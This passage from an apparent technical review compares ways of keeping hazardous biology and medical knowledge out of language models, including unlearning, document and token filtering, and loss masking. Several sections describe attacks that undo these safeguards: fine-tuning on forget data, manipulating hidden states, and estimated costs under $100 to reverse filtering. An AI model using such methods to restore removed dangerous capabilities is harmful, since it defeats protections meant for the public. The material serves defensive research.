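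Their attack followed the same logic as Deeb and Roger's. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about celebrities, fine-tuned it on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the rest. When they had used RMU to remove the facts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from zero to 53%, or to 76% with three tenths of the facts. The original model scored 92%. With their own method, which penalises the model for newly suppressing the right answer, accuracy reached only 15% and 14% in the same two tests. Guessing on these questions seems to give about 33%, so those scores are no evidence of recovered knowledge. But scores below guessing may also mean that the model is still suppressing the right answers.

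Even harmless training can weaken this kind of suppression. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 1,000 ordinary instructions brought back 13% to 33% of the answers, depending on the method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that a model retrained without the forget data should not recover the forgotten content from harmless text.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, trace the weakness to where unlearning methods make their changes. The strongest patterns in a model's response to text about biological weapons are mostly shared with harmless text, because they reflect common words and broad topics such as viruses. Older methods put 33% to 41% of the analysed part of their changes into the 50 strongest patterns, and a fine-tuning attacker puts 34% there, so the attacker tends to reverse the same changes. RepSelect suppresses the strongest patterns in the gradient before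 each unlearning step, which leaves about 6% of its changes there.

On biology questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model treated with RepSelect gave the right answer an average probability of 0.017, which rose to at most 0.033 during ten passes of relearning. Across three models and five subjects, the reduction that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method. That multiple should be interpreted with some care, because Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. By then, RMU had hardly reduced the Llama model's biology knowledge, so relearning had little to reverse.

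The test questions were also absent from both the unlearning data and the attacker's data, so RepSelect must have affected something that many facts in the subject share, such as how the model retrieves them. This is useful to a developer who cannot list every dangerous fact, but it does not show whether the individual facts are gone.

Other recent results are mixed:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's attack and compared models that started with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set. Its method consistently left less for the attacker to recover.
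- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods, but not as well as retraining without the forget set.
- *BLADE* (2026), published in August, scored 0.97 out of 1 in one test that combined forgetting with retained ability. Its performance still suffered after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

So the 2024 result no longer applies to every method. Some newer ones survive attacks that defeat RMU, without the extra compute needed to train a new network to imitate the unlearned one. But none of these results shows that a model with post-hoc unlearning matches one that never learned the material in pretraining.

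### Giving every model the same small lesson

Roland and colleagues use a simpler version of the relearning attack, which they call elicitation. They fine-tune every model on the same small sample of forget text, keep the version with the lowest loss, and recalculate its compute ratio. For their realistic subjects, the sample is 512 passages, or about half a million tokens.

The children's story experiment used a sample of 128 stories from each forgotten category. It tested MaxEnt, a post-hoc method that trains a model towards even guessing on forget text. MaxEnt's compute ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the level of the ordinary model. The filtered models, which had never trained on those categories, also improved, from 0.78 to 0.87, so some improvement is normal even without hidden knowledge. The evidence against MaxEnt is that its final ratio was well above that of the filtered models.

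A small budget suits this purpose because it is enough to uncover a suppressed capability but not to teach a whole subject. It also represents a weak attacker, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger budget would partly restore the capability even in filtered models. The sample stays the same size while larger models train on more data, so the attack is a smaller fraction of their original training, which alone would probably make them look more resistant.

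### Why attack budgets do not transfer between papers

Researchers often summarise an attack in one number, such as how many tokens or steps it takes to restore a capability, but that number depends heavily on how they set up the attack.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Attack data | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Up to 92 million tokens of biology, mixed equally with other text | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss |
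| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Compute ratio at the lowest loss reached |
| Deeb and Roger | Mainly 8 billion | 628 questions | Accuracy on 157 other questions |
| Sondej and colleagues, biology | 8 to 15.7 billion | 282 short texts | Highest answer probability on 95 other questions |
| *BLADE* | 1 and 3 billion | One pass over the forget set | Fall in a combined score |

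Changing only the error at which the attack ends can change the result. In the earlier two-parameter example, a model that had never trained on the unwanted fact began with an error of 1, while ten reversed steps left an error of about 58. Ordinary training halves the error at each step. If the attack ends once the error is 0.5 or less, the untrained model needs one step and the reversed model needs seven. If it ends at 0.01 or less, they need seven and 13. The reversed model therefore looks seven times as resistant as the untrained model at the first threshold, but less than twice as resistant at the second.

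Matching an unfiltered model's loss is a demanding standard for recovery, and it gets harder to meet as the unfiltered model learns more. A benchmark score can return to normal much earlier, since choosing the right option takes less knowledge than predicting a whole article. A badly chosen learning rate also makes any model look robust. Shilov and colleagues report that their method takes seven times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and Rathi and Radford report a tenfold advantage for token filtering over an unlearning method. These figures do not show that token filtering is more robust than Shilov and colleagues' method.

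### Does slow relearning prove absence?

Fast relearning doesn't by itself show that a model has hidden knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge can also learn it quickly if it has the right background. For example, a model that knows general biology and reads scientific papers well needs only the missing details, and it may pick them up from a small amount of text. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if a comparable model without that knowledge learns more slowly.

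A model can also know a subject but be slow to recover it, because some methods deliberately make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to the hidden states for harmful text. After trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Someone who tried fewer settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit aim, in experiments that include image classifiers. Slow relearning is then partly a result of the training objective, so it is poor evidence that the information is gone.

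General damage to a model can also slow relearning. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general text. Their model took about as many steps to reach the target biology loss as the one trained without articles labelled as biology. But its biology loss fell faster at first, a difference that the total number of steps doesn't show. They interpret this faster drop as a sign that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed.

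## Pretraining experiments that delete whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without the unwanted text, and attacked them with more fine-tuning than in any earlier study they could find. Chen and colleagues also trained matched pairs of models at Anthropic but did not attack them.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove text related to biological weapons from about 410 million web documents. Running a neural network over all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so they began with a word list. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 model extract the technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had marked as relevant to such weapons. They then dropped terms that had little to do with biological risk or were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral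 assembly".

A document with at least two of these terms counts as suspicious. This applied to 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a final phase of training on higher-quality text that included many scientific papers. A small classifier called ModernBERT can then check the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones. The researchers set a strict threshold, deleting any document that the classifier rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous.

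The main comparison was between two filters. The "strong filter" deletes every suspicious document. The "weak filter" deletes the same web documents but uses the classifier to keep some of the suspicious annealing documents, so it removes 4.96% of annealing documents instead of 9.36%. Even using the classifier in both phases would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing text. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same token counts. Everything else was the same, so any difference in scores comes from the deleted documents or from chance.

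### Exam scores before any attack

The biology questions in WMDP are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored above 50% without being given the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also ran a harder test, called a cloze test, where the prompt doesn't list the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

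| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

On the cloze test, both filtered models score about at chance. On multiple choice, they still score 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Some of that 9 or 10 points may come from general biology knowledge or from shortcuts that the researchers failed to remove.

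We can't tell from the table which filter is better, because with 868 questions the sampling error on each multiple-choice score is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the two filters. The weak filter also may not have improved general ability. Most of its higher average comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the weakly filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 47%. Chance variation between training runs could explain much of that difference.

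Deleting biology text might have removed practice exams too, leaving the model worse at answering questions in general. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions that contained none of the blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the WMDP questions, so the gap between them remained. Unfamiliarity with exams therefore explains little of the filtered model's lower score.

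### What 10,000 steps of fine-tuning recovered

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 24,453 papers about the subject the filter targeted. Training made two passes over the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The makers of WMDP had used papers from this collection to write its questions, so the papers were very well suited to preparing a model for the benchmark.

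The alternative to filtering was circuit-breaking, a post-hoc method similar to RMU. It trains small add-on modules at six layers so that the hidden states for forget text point at right angles to their original direction, while those for other text stay the same. A second version also trains against an adversary that tampers with the hidden states to restore the knowledge. The researchers applied both versions to the unfiltered model. Before the attack, circuit-breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test.

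Fine-tuning returned the circuit-breaking model to the unfiltered model's level after what O'Brien and colleagues call "only a minor amount of tampering". The filtered models also improved, but ended noticeably below the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-hoc methods did. Circuit-breaking also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

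Deeb and Roger had no such comparison for real facts. Here, training on the same papers quickly restored the capability in the circuit-breaking model, which had been trained on the deleted text, but built it only slowly in a model that had never been trained on that text. The circuit-breaking model must therefore have kept much of what it had learned. The result does not cover newer unlearning methods such as RepSelect, which may resist retraining for longer.

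One attack did work on the filtered models. The researchers adjusted a model's hidden states directly until it answered 32 sample questions correctly. This also raised its score on other multiple-choice questions but not its cloze score, so they suspect that the adjustments act as a general trick for picking the right option.

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that deletion works for facts but not for propensities. To test this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After full fine-tuning on harmful answers, the unfiltered model scored 0.55 and the filtered model 0.56 on a measure of successful compliance with harmful requests. When the prompt instead contained examples of compliance, the filtered model was more compliant, scoring 0.85 against 0.67.

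### How expensive is it to undo the deletion?

O'Brien and colleagues claim only that deletion makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, and they expect that enough good data would overcome this resistance. Their fine-tuning attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That figure is probably a little too low, because the attack they priced did not fully restore the capability that filtering had removed. It also assumes that the attacker already has the papers.

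Their own experiment is more worrying. They worked with protein language models, which predict missing amino acids much as other models predict missing words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Deletion worked at first, and better on larger models. On one test, predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

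Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, predicting viral sequences with the largest model, cost between $47 and $79 and took at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% as many as pretraining. In proportion to pretraining, that is about seven times as long as the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter language models, so a longer attack might have closed the gap in those models too. Proteins are an unusual case, though, because the attacker can train on exactly the kind of data that the test uses. Most of the measured effect also came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses.

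For language models, then, much depends on how hard it is to find good text. An attacker could try to collect it by running a similar filter over public web data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning on 80,000 of the annealing documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. The weakly filtered model learned less from 150 million tokens of these documents than from the same amount of text from the expert-selected papers. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

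### Adding other defences to a filtered model

Circuit-breaking and filtering fail in different ways, so O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit-breaking to the filtered models. The combination resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples and direct manipulation of the hidden states better than filtering alone. It also stopped the models from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone does not do. Circuit-breaking added little, if any, protection against fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning removes it early on and leaves an ordinary filtered model.

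They also tried to weaken a model more than filtering alone would by teaching it false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 papers twice, once with plausible errors and once with nonsense about cell biology, and mixed the results into the annealing text of a filtered model. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test but otherwise did not help, and it often raised the model's scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the model better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

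### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They had no labelled examples, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It answered WMDP questions to produce harmful documents and ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones.

They used these documents to compare six classifiers. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags. F1 combines the two into one score, with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.94. Only the smaller model needed little enough compute to scan the whole training set.

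Chen and colleagues then used the larger model to double-check what the small one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter, so the double-check made the filtering worse. The researchers suggest that real training documents look different from the synthetic ones. A high score on a convenient test set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on a real corpus.

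In the end they used the small classifier alone. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, and gave both the same number of examples. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured against guessing, the relative fall is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both accuracies have an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, accuracy above chance fell by 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points, so the effect is real but small in absolute terms. The weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues cut accuracy above chance by 50% on multiple choice and 84% on the cloze test, but their unfiltered model started further above chance and they removed text much more aggressively.

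Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and harmless science did not drop significantly, while those for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The result is evidence that a developer can lower scores on the targeted knowledge without obvious damage to other abilities. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their result doesn't show how long the reduction would last.

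### What 44% precision means when hazardous text is rare

The word list of O'Brien and colleagues had a precision of 44.02% and a recall of 98.21% in their tests. At first sight, this suggests that almost half of the deleted documents were hazardous. But hazardous documents made up 36% of the test set, and they must be far rarer on the web. Precision depends heavily on that share:

precision = recall × h / (share of all documents deleted)

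where h is the share of documents that are hazardous. We know that the word list flagged 8.42% of the web documents. If we also assume that its recall was 98.21%, we can work out what happens to each million documents for different values of h.

| Hazardous share (h) | Hazardous, deleted | Harmless, deleted | Hazardous, missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 37,065 | 47,135 | 675 | 44% |
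| 1% | 9,821 | 74,379 | 179 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 982 | 83,218 | 18 | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 84,102 | 2 | 0.1% |

A precision of 44% would require 3.8% of the web documents to be hazardous, but the researchers' own labels imply that only about 1% of the corpus is. Of the roughly 75,000 web documents that the word list flagged, Llama 3.3 classified only 8,538 (11%) as hazardous. Even the 1% estimate may be too high, because the researchers had told Llama to count borderline cases as hazardous.

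The strong filter deleted about 34.5 million web documents, of which roughly 4 million were hazardous (a precision of 11%) and the other 30 million or so were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues print examples of the deleted documents, including a news story about oil prices that mentions Covid. The word list also contains everyday medical and laboratory vocabulary, such as "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

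Deleting the documents barely changed scores on the general tests, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that deleting too little is a more common problem than deleting too much. But these tests are not very sensitive to the likely damage. The separate biology score leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP, and a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a difference in those fields.

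A better classifier would reduce the waste. When the researchers deleted only the documents that ModernBERT rated more likely hazardous than not, the share of deleted web documents fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. That is close to the 1% estimated from Llama's labels, but the two figures are not independent because ModernBERT was trained partly on those labels.

The recall figure is less reliable than it looks. The word list had already flagged every web document in the test set, so the test could not reveal any hazardous web pages that the list had missed. A forum post that describes a dangerous technique in plain language, for example, might contain none of the listed terms. The test found about 194 misses, all of them scientific papers or versions of those papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams.

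Small changes in recall matter in a corpus of this size. If 1% of the 410 million documents are hazardous, a recall of 98.21% leaves about 73,000 of them in the training data, three times the number of papers in the fine-tuning attack. A recall of 90% would leave about 410,000. The near-chance cloze scores suggest that the filter caught enough hazardous documents for this exam, but a filter would need higher recall to keep out a capability that a model can learn from a handful of documents.

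### The missing comparison with gradient methods

Comparing the matched models shows that deletion outlasts the post-hoc safeguards tested. Neither team trained a model that kept the flagged documents but ignored, reversed or confined their gradients, so the experiments don't establish whether deletion is better than altering gradients during pretraining.

The loss of the 30 million harmless documents is one reason to make that comparison. Deletion also discards the harmless sentences in hazardous documents, though removing individual tokens could reduce that loss. A method that keeps the text might let the model learn more from it, but it risks preserving some of the hazardous knowledge too. Glarou and Jaggi have since compared filtering alone with filtering plus reversed steps.

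## Experiments comparing token removal with loss masking

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, to discard less harmless text. They compared two methods on the same tokens in the same documents, which differ only in whether the unwanted tokens are removed or stay in the model's input but are excluded from the loss. Their experiment is therefore the most direct comparison of deleting data with suppressing its gradients.

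### Two objectives

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of a document, and let the weight wᵢ be 0 if token i belongs to the forget set and 1 if it does not. Loss masking minimises

L_mask = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is ordinary training with the forget tokens' own losses left out. Token removal minimises

L_remove = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃₁, …, x̃ᵢ₋₁)

where x̃ⱼ is the original token if wⱼ = 1 and a fixed placeholder, the same one everywhere, if wⱼ = 0. The losses that count are the same in both formulas. Only the text that the model reads before each prediction is different.

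In the two-parameter model discussed earlier, a weight of 0 was the same as deletion. That is also true of a whole document, because a document with no losses produces no gradient. But if a single token inside a document has a weight of 0, the model doesn't learn to predict that token but still uses it to predict what follows.

### How a masked token still teaches the model

Take the sentence "Leishmaniasis spreads through the bite of the sand fly", and suppose that the classifier marks only the first word, which we can treat as a single token. Loss masking then works like this:

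1. In the forward pass, the model looks up the numbers it stores for "Leishmaniasis", called the token's embedding. Its layers turn them into hidden states.
2. When the model has to predict "fly", an operation called attention lets it draw on the hidden states of all the earlier words, including "Leishmaniasis".
3. "Fly" is a retained token, so its loss counts, and the backward pass carries its gradient to the hidden states of "Leishmaniasis".
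4. The gradient continues from those hidden states to the parameters that produced them, including the embedding. After the update, the word is a slightly better clue that a sand fly is coming.

So the model gets no practice in writing "Leishmaniasis" but plenty of practice in using it. If h_k is a hidden state of the masked token k and ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, the gradient that reaches h_k is

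∂L_mask/∂h_k = Σ_{i>k} wᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂h_k

Masking removes the loss terms for other forget tokens, but every later retained token still contributes to the loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which estimates how training data change a finished model, also distinguishes a token's influence as an input from its influence as an output.

With token removal, gradients still flow back to the same position, but they reach the placeholder instead of the removed token. The model may learn that something spreads through the bite of a sand fly, but it can't connect this to leishmaniasis. The disadvantage is that the model has to predict the retained tokens from text with many tokens missing.

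Loss masking can teach a model a lot about words it almost never writes. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used it for this purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on profiles of invented authors, masking the loss only on the authors' names. They then asked the model questions that named an author and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

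| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the profiles | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Loss masking on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. Masking preserved (20.8 − 3.5) / (28.2 − 3.5), or about 70%, of the gain in correct answers. Wang and colleagues intended this result, but it would be a failure for a developer who wanted to keep the knowledge out. If a filter marks the name of a pathogen but misses a sentence about its properties, the model can still learn which pathogen has them.

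### Labelling medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did badly on medical exams after training on ordinary web text, which would have left little medical knowledge to remove. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine (the forget domain) while preserving knowledge of biology, a related subject. They defined medicine mostly to match their exams, so it includes virology, neurology and human physiology but not psychiatry, epidemiology or wellness.

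Whole documents are fairly easy to label, but tokens are much harder. To label tokens, the researchers used an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another model's hidden states as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "references to health and medical information". The researchers had one Claude model describe each feature and another decide whether the description was medical. After they dropped poorly described features, 600 medical ones remained.

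A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one medical feature is active on it at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens are added. The rule can therefore mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

Running this procedure over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label data for training a classifier that needs less. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words on either side of "virus" determine whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. It had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose alternative.

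Deleting whole documents is crude because many contain only a little medical text. By the autoencoder's labels, about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. In the other 40%, some tokens were medical, but no more than a tenth, and a document filter must either keep those tokens or delete the whole document. The researchers' document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical by the autoencoder's labels.

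### What the filtered models could still do

Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models and varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering.

Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The slowdowns mentioned earlier, more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering, come from the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a model trained with 7,000 times less compute would be about 1/84 the size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal was therefore about as good as an ordinary model with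 22 million parameters, while the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million.

But the smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The headline figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the ordinary models' curve beyond its last measured point. I take it as evidence of a slowdown of around a thousandfold or more, not as a precise measurement.

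Loss also tends to make both kinds of token filtering look more effective than they are. Each time a model learns to predict a retained token, training lowers the probability of every other token. Training never raises the probability of a word that the filter always marks, so that probability falls even if the model has learned what the word means. The logit calibration of Shilov and colleagues would correct part of this, but the slowdowns were calculated from uncorrected losses.

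This problem affects exams less. After training on general multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on MedMCQA, taken from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, based on the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. Document filtering also brought scores on the two medical exams close to chance, so it is hard to distinguish the methods by these scores.

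Free answers show a larger difference. The researchers gave chat versions of the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Models with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model by one of the paper's figures, and as little as a twentieth as often by another. Document filtering did less damage. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the models answered roughly as follows:

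- **Ordinary training:** from food contaminated with a particular bacterium, which is correct.
- **Document filtering:** from food poisoning, caused by *Salmonella* and other wrong culprits.
- **Loss masking:** from bullying, peer pressure and social media.
- **Token removal:** from cell division.

Another answer suggests what a model might learn from masked words. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the loss-masked model recommended a healthy diet and regular exercise for diabetes. The model trained with token removal gave a vague answer about therapy. The filter probably often left advice on diet and exercise unmasked as wellness content, so the loss-masked model could have learned to predict such advice after the word "diabetes". That would fit the mechanism, but one pair of answers is only an illustration.

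### The fourfold gap under attack

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the ordinary model's loss on such papers. For each model, they used the learning rate that got there fastest. They also attacked a model treated with RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles hidden states. At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than document filtering, 3 times fewer than loss masking and 13 times fewer than token removal. If we call RMU's requirement T, the others follow:

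| Method | Tokens needed to match the ordinary model | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | T | 0.7 |
| Document filtering | 1.5T | 1 |
| Loss masking | 3T | 2 |
| Token removal | 13T | 8.7 |

The attacker therefore needed 13T / 3T ≈ 4.3 times as much fine-tuning against token removal as against loss masking. The published numbers are rounded, so the true ratio could be between about 3.6 and 5.4. Keeping the medical words in the model's input during pretraining cut the fine-tuning the attacker needed by about three quarters.

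Loss masking still did better than document filtering, even though the masked model received every medical word in the training set as input. So most of what a model learns about medicine seems to come from predicting medical words, and a smaller but useful part from receiving them as input. Document filtering is also at a disadvantage because it misses scattered medical sentences, which the model then receives as input and learns to predict.

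RMU looked best before the attack, with a loss on medical papers of 10.73, about three times that of the model with token removal. Its loss then fell steeply within a couple of steps. The losses of the filtered models fell gradually, as one would expect if they were learning the subject instead of recovering it.

The comparison between masking and removal is unusually well controlled, because both use the same labels and ignore the same losses. But it does not show whether the masked model has stored medical facts that fine-tuning uncovers, or is just familiar with the vocabulary and can therefore learn the facts faster. The model trained with token removal has hardly ever read words such as "catheter" and must first learn to process them. Deeb and Roger's attack, which tests a model on facts that the attacker never supplied, could help distinguish these explanations, but Rathi and Radford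 did not use it.

The size of token removal's advantage is also uncertain. Glarou and Jaggi used token removal as a baseline for gradient ascent, and their models, which had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, needed only 1.26 to 2.16 times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after document filtering. The ratio was highest for their largest model, so model size might explain part of the difference, but they also chose different filtering rates and used a different optimizer.

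### Tokens as targets and as context

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested the same mechanism with wrong words instead of medical ones. They wrote the training objective with two copies of the text:

L(θ; c, y) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The model reads the context copy c and learns to predict the target copy y. In ordinary training the copies are identical. Loss masking takes the forget tokens out of y but leaves them in c, while token removal takes them out of both.

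The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in one copy or in both, and measured how much worse the resulting model predicted clean text. Some replacements were random, and others were wrong words that were plausible after the preceding text, according to a small language model. After "the bite of the sand", for example, a random replacement might be "invoice" and a plausible one "dune".

The plausible words did less damage than the random ones as targets, but more as context. The pattern appeared in a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and in finished Qwen3 models that the researchers trained further. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore an absurd word, while a plausible one misleads it about what comes next.

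Yuan and colleagues then gave the training program the exact positions of the plausible wrong words and masked their losses. If masking a token cancelled its influence, this should have repaired most of the damage, but it repaired none. The GPT-2 model ended up 13% further from the clean model than without masking, and the SmolLM2 model was practically unchanged. Masking also removed about a tenth of the prediction targets, which may explain why GPT-2 got worse.

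Adding a flag, a small learned signal, to the input at each wrong word worked better. This kept every loss while letting the model use the flag when predicting later words. The flags repaired 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2, whereas flags at random positions in GPT-2 repaired none.

This is good evidence that a token still affects what a model learns when its own loss is masked. But we can't infer from it how much medical knowledge a model would still learn under loss masking, because medical text is mostly correct and the study measured damage to general prediction. The researchers also didn't try replacing the wrong words with a placeholder, which would have been the equivalent of token removal.

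### When reading the tokens does not matter

If a masked token leaks knowledge by helping the model predict later words, loss masking should be enough for tokens that don't help, such as random account numbers. The text after an account number would usually be the same if the number were different.

In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on programming conversations that contained 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and file paths. They masked stretches of text to which a public model assigned low probability. An attacker then received about the first three quarters of each value and had 128 attempts to complete it.

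| Treatment of the selected tokens | Private values recovered | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Gradient multiplied by 0.25 | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Loss masked | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Loss masked, and later tokens unable to read them | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Whole examples deleted | 2.0% | 28.0% |

Loss masking worked as well here as deleting the tokens, so preventing the model from reading them brought no further benefit. Deleting whole examples left only 293 of 11,250 conversations and ruined the programming score. Multiplying the gradient by 0.25 still let the attacker recover about a third of the values, which illustrates why down-weighting is weak. The first and third rows are averages of three training runs and the others come from one run each, so small differences mean little.

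The attack also tested whether the model could write the secret itself, which is the ability that loss masking targets. Masking is therefore probably enough to stop a model from reciting a password. This reasoning doesn't extend to knowledge of a dangerous subject, because the subject's terms help a model predict the text around them.

### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never learned?

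Filtering might make a model harder to control, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise questions about it. Similarly, earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxic language.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

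The researchers suggest that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. Toxic language is different because its words also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has trained on them. This explanation also fits the result for loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the training text, so they should stand out less to the model.

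If all medical words are simply unfamiliar to a model, it should also struggle to tell one branch of medicine from another. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 61-million-parameter models. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text about equally well however the models had been trained, but they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease when the models had been trained with token filtering. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

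Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied the harder task of refusing dangerous biology questions while answering harmless virology questions. They further trained finished models on text in which a special marker preceded each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to give the hazardous answer when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 33 of 166 harmless virology questions, compared with 97 after refusal training alone.

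The experiments also varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a correlation of 0.54, or 0.68 when the training answers were several sentences long.

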